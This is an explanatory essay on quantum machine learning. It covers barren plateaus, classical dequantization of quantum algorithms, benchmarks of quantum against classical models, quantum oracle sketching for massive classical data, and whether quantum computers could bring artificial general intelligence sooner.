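Researchers can also build a quantum neural network instead of speeding up an ordinary one. It is a circuit whose gates have adjustable settings, such as the angle by which a gate rotates a qubit. An ordinary computer runs the circuit many times, estimates how a small change in each setting would affect the average result, and adjusts the settings to reduce the error.

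In many large circuits, almost no setting has a measurable effect, because the amplitudes spread over so many possible results that the average barely changes. Training is then like looking for the way downhill on flat ground, so researchers call the problem a barren plateau. *When AI meets quantum information* (2026), a review of the field, describes it as the central threat to training quantum models.

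If the typical slope halves with each extra qubit, it is about a thousandth at 10 qubits. Measurements are random, and the number of runs needed grows with the square of the precision, so detecting a slope that small takes about a million runs. At 50 qubits it takes about 10³⁰ runs. A computer doing a million runs a second would need about 40 quadrillion years for a single adjustment.

Hardware noise can shrink the training gradients further. AI can help by choosing better starting points, but *Beyond QAOA* (2026) warns against taking such improvements as a sign that barren plateaus have gone away.

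Circuits with a suitable structure avoid the problem, but the same structure often makes them easy to simulate on a classical computer, so the quantum computer is not needed. *Research progress on quantum neural networks and quantum machine learning* (2026) describes how this happened to one promising design, the quantum convolutional network.

The trade-off may not be universal. *Structure makes quantum circuits trainable* (2026) describes a trainable circuit that spreads over exponentially large spaces, and argues that trainability alone doesn't make a circuit easy to simulate. It doesn't claim a quantum advantage, however. A circuit that was trainable, hard to simulate and good at a practical task would be an important discovery.

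### Classical algorithms that caught up

The best-known quantum speedup to disappear was in an algorithm for recommending products, which had seemed exponentially faster than any classical one. In 2018 Ewin Tang found a classical algorithm fast enough to remove the exponential gap. Aaronson, who taught Tang, describes the discovery in *Customers who liked this quantum recommendation engine might also like its dequantization*.

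Both algorithms assume that a few underlying tastes explain most of what customers buy. Tang's method randomly samples a few entries from the table of customers and products, choosing each with a probability proportional to the square of its value. Measuring a quantum state samples its amplitudes in the same way. If a few tastes dominate the table, they show up even in a small sample, so the quantum computer has no great advantage.

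Tang later did the same for quantum versions of clustering and of principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns in data. The blog post *a setback for quantum machine learning* (2021) explains that the quantum methods keep a smaller speedup, but that the overhead of error correction would probably cancel it.

Defenders of the quantum methods reply that the comparison isn't always fair. *Revisiting dequantization and quantum advantage in learning tasks* (2021) shows that the kind of data access Tang's algorithms rely on can be much more powerful than receiving the data as quantum states. This matters for measurements of molecules or materials, which may arrive in quantum form. It matters less for text, pictures and shopping records, which a company can organise however it likes. Tang's methods also need data with a few dominant patterns, so they don't rule out every use of the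 linear-equations algorithm.

### Ordinary models win a fair test

Theory settles little about quantum neural networks, so researchers test small ones by simulating them on ordinary computers. In *Better than classical?*, Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld (2024) tested 12 influential quantum models, using up to 18 qubits, on 160 datasets whose items had to be sorted into two classes. Standard classical models, with no special design for the tasks, did better overall.

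The team also removed entanglement, the link between qubits that makes large quantum circuits hard to simulate. Many of the models did just as well or better without it, although two of the stronger ones got worse. The quantum models didn't catch up as the problems got harder.

The earlier literature suggested almost the opposite. Bowles and colleagues looked at 55 papers that compared models. About 40% reported that a quantum model beat a classical one, and only three reported that it didn't.

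Bowles and colleagues show how published results could favor quantum models without any dishonesty, even if those models are worse on average. Suppose classical models score 0.65 on average and quantum models 0.55, with some random variation. If 100 researchers each try 20 quantum designs and publish only their best, the published quantum average is 0.74, well above the classical average. Bowles and colleagues worked at Xanadu, a company that builds quantum computers, so they had no obvious reason to want a negative result.

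The study's results are weak evidence about much larger machines, because a model that is mediocre at 18 qubits could be excellent at 1,000. Spiropulu and Neven point out that researchers discovered by trial and error that classical neural networks work, and that nobody can yet do the same with large quantum ones. They write "We don't know yet" about whether the theoretical advantages matter in practice.

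*Quantum-enhanced Large Language Models on Quantum Hardware via Cayley Unitary Adapters* (2026) reports adding small quantum circuits to Llama 3.1 8B, a widely used language model, and running them on a 156-qubit IBM quantum computer. The model got 1.4% better at predicting text, with only 6,000 extra parameters. However, ordinary chips had already trained the model before the circuits were added. Small classical additions can improve a trained model too, so the gain is weak evidence for a quantum advantage. In the tests by Bowles and colleagues, models that mixed quantum and classical parts performed much like their purely classical versions.

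### Where quantum computers provably learn better

Quantum computers have a proven advantage when the data are themselves quantum states. Spiropulu and Neven describe a 2022 experiment in which Google and several universities showed that a quantum computer could learn some properties of such data from exponentially fewer examples than any classical method. A quantum computer can process the states together before measuring them, which keeps information that is lost when each state is measured separately. The advantage appeared even on a noisy machine without error correction. It could be very valuable in physics and chemistry, but language models learn from text, which contains no quantum states.

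The strongest result so far for ordinary data came in April 2026. In *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026), including Neven, proved that a small quantum computer can do certain learning tasks with exponentially less memory than a classical one. Their method, quantum oracle sketching, needs no QRAM. The computer reads one item of data, makes a tiny rotation to the matching part of its quantum state, and discards the item. After many items, the rotations add up to a good approximation of the whole dataset, which a quantum algorithm can then query.

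Unlike most claims of quantum advantage, this one doesn't rest on the unproved belief that BQP is larger than P. Zhao and colleagues also calculated that, with fewer than 60 logical qubits, the method would tell positive film reviews from negative ones and sort cells by their active genes using 10,000 to a million times less memory than the classical methods they compared it with. They left comparisons with classical methods tailored to these datasets for later work.

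But the gain is in memory, not speed. The number of items the computer must read grows in proportion to

N × Q² ÷ ε,

where N is the size of the data, Q is how many times the algorithm consults them and ε is the error it can tolerate. For a billion entries, ten consultations and an error of 10%, that is about a trillion items, leaving out a constant factor. At 10,000 items a second, reading them would take three years. A laptop could simply store the billion entries. Zhao and colleagues accept that a classical computer with enough memory may well be faster, though they think the quantum computer could do many of the rotations in parallel.

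The advantage therefore matters most when data arrive too fast or in too large a volume to store, as in a particle collider. The text used to train language models can be stored easily. Ten trillion pieces of text at two bytes each take up 20 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives.

The tasks are also much simpler than training a language model. The two main ones are classification, which here means drawing one straight boundary between two groups, and finding the strongest pattern in the data. Haimeng Zhao, the lead author, writes in *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI* that the results "do not yet imply immediate utility" for large language models. Zhao compares quantum AI today to machine learning before neural networks took over, when researchers relied on proofs because they lacked the computing power to experiment.

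The method is not ready for today's quantum computers either. In *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching*, Markidis (2026) tried a version of it on matching DNA sequences. This version needed relatively few samples, but its circuits were too long for existing machines. Markidis also prepared the circuits in advance on an ordinary computer, which gives up the guaranteed memory saving. To keep that saving, a quantum computer would have to take in new data while it runs and preserve its quantum state throughout.

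### Useful, helpful or necessary

A quantum computer could be a useful tool for an AI, much as it would be for a human chemist, without making the AI learn any faster. Spiropulu and Neven compare it to a programmable chemistry laboratory. It could calculate how electrons behave in molecules that are too complicated for classical computers, and an ordinary AI could then train on the results. Hoefler and colleagues also think chemistry and materials science are the most promising uses, because the input is small and the speedup can be exponential.

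To bring AGI sooner, a quantum computer would have to reduce the compute needed for training. Effective compute is growing about 11-fold a year, so a tenfold reduction would bring a given level of AI about one year sooner, and a thousandfold reduction about three years sooner. The same reductions would save more time if that growth slowed.

No known quantum algorithm offers savings like these for the models that companies train now. Gundlach and colleagues think quantum computers would need a breakthrough to make a real difference to this kind of AI in the next decade or two. They acknowledge that ordinary chips might stop improving in the 2030s, and that researchers might find better quantum algorithms once they have good quantum computers to test them on.

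A quantum computer would be necessary for artificial general intelligence only if people could do something that ordinary chips can't. Factoring huge numbers, simulating molecules and searching through 10²⁰ possibilities don't qualify, because people can't do them either. Learning from few examples looks like a better candidate, since people are still much better at it than AI. But the proof that quantum computers can learn from exponentially fewer examples applies to learning about quantum states, not to learning from ordinary data such as the speech children hear.
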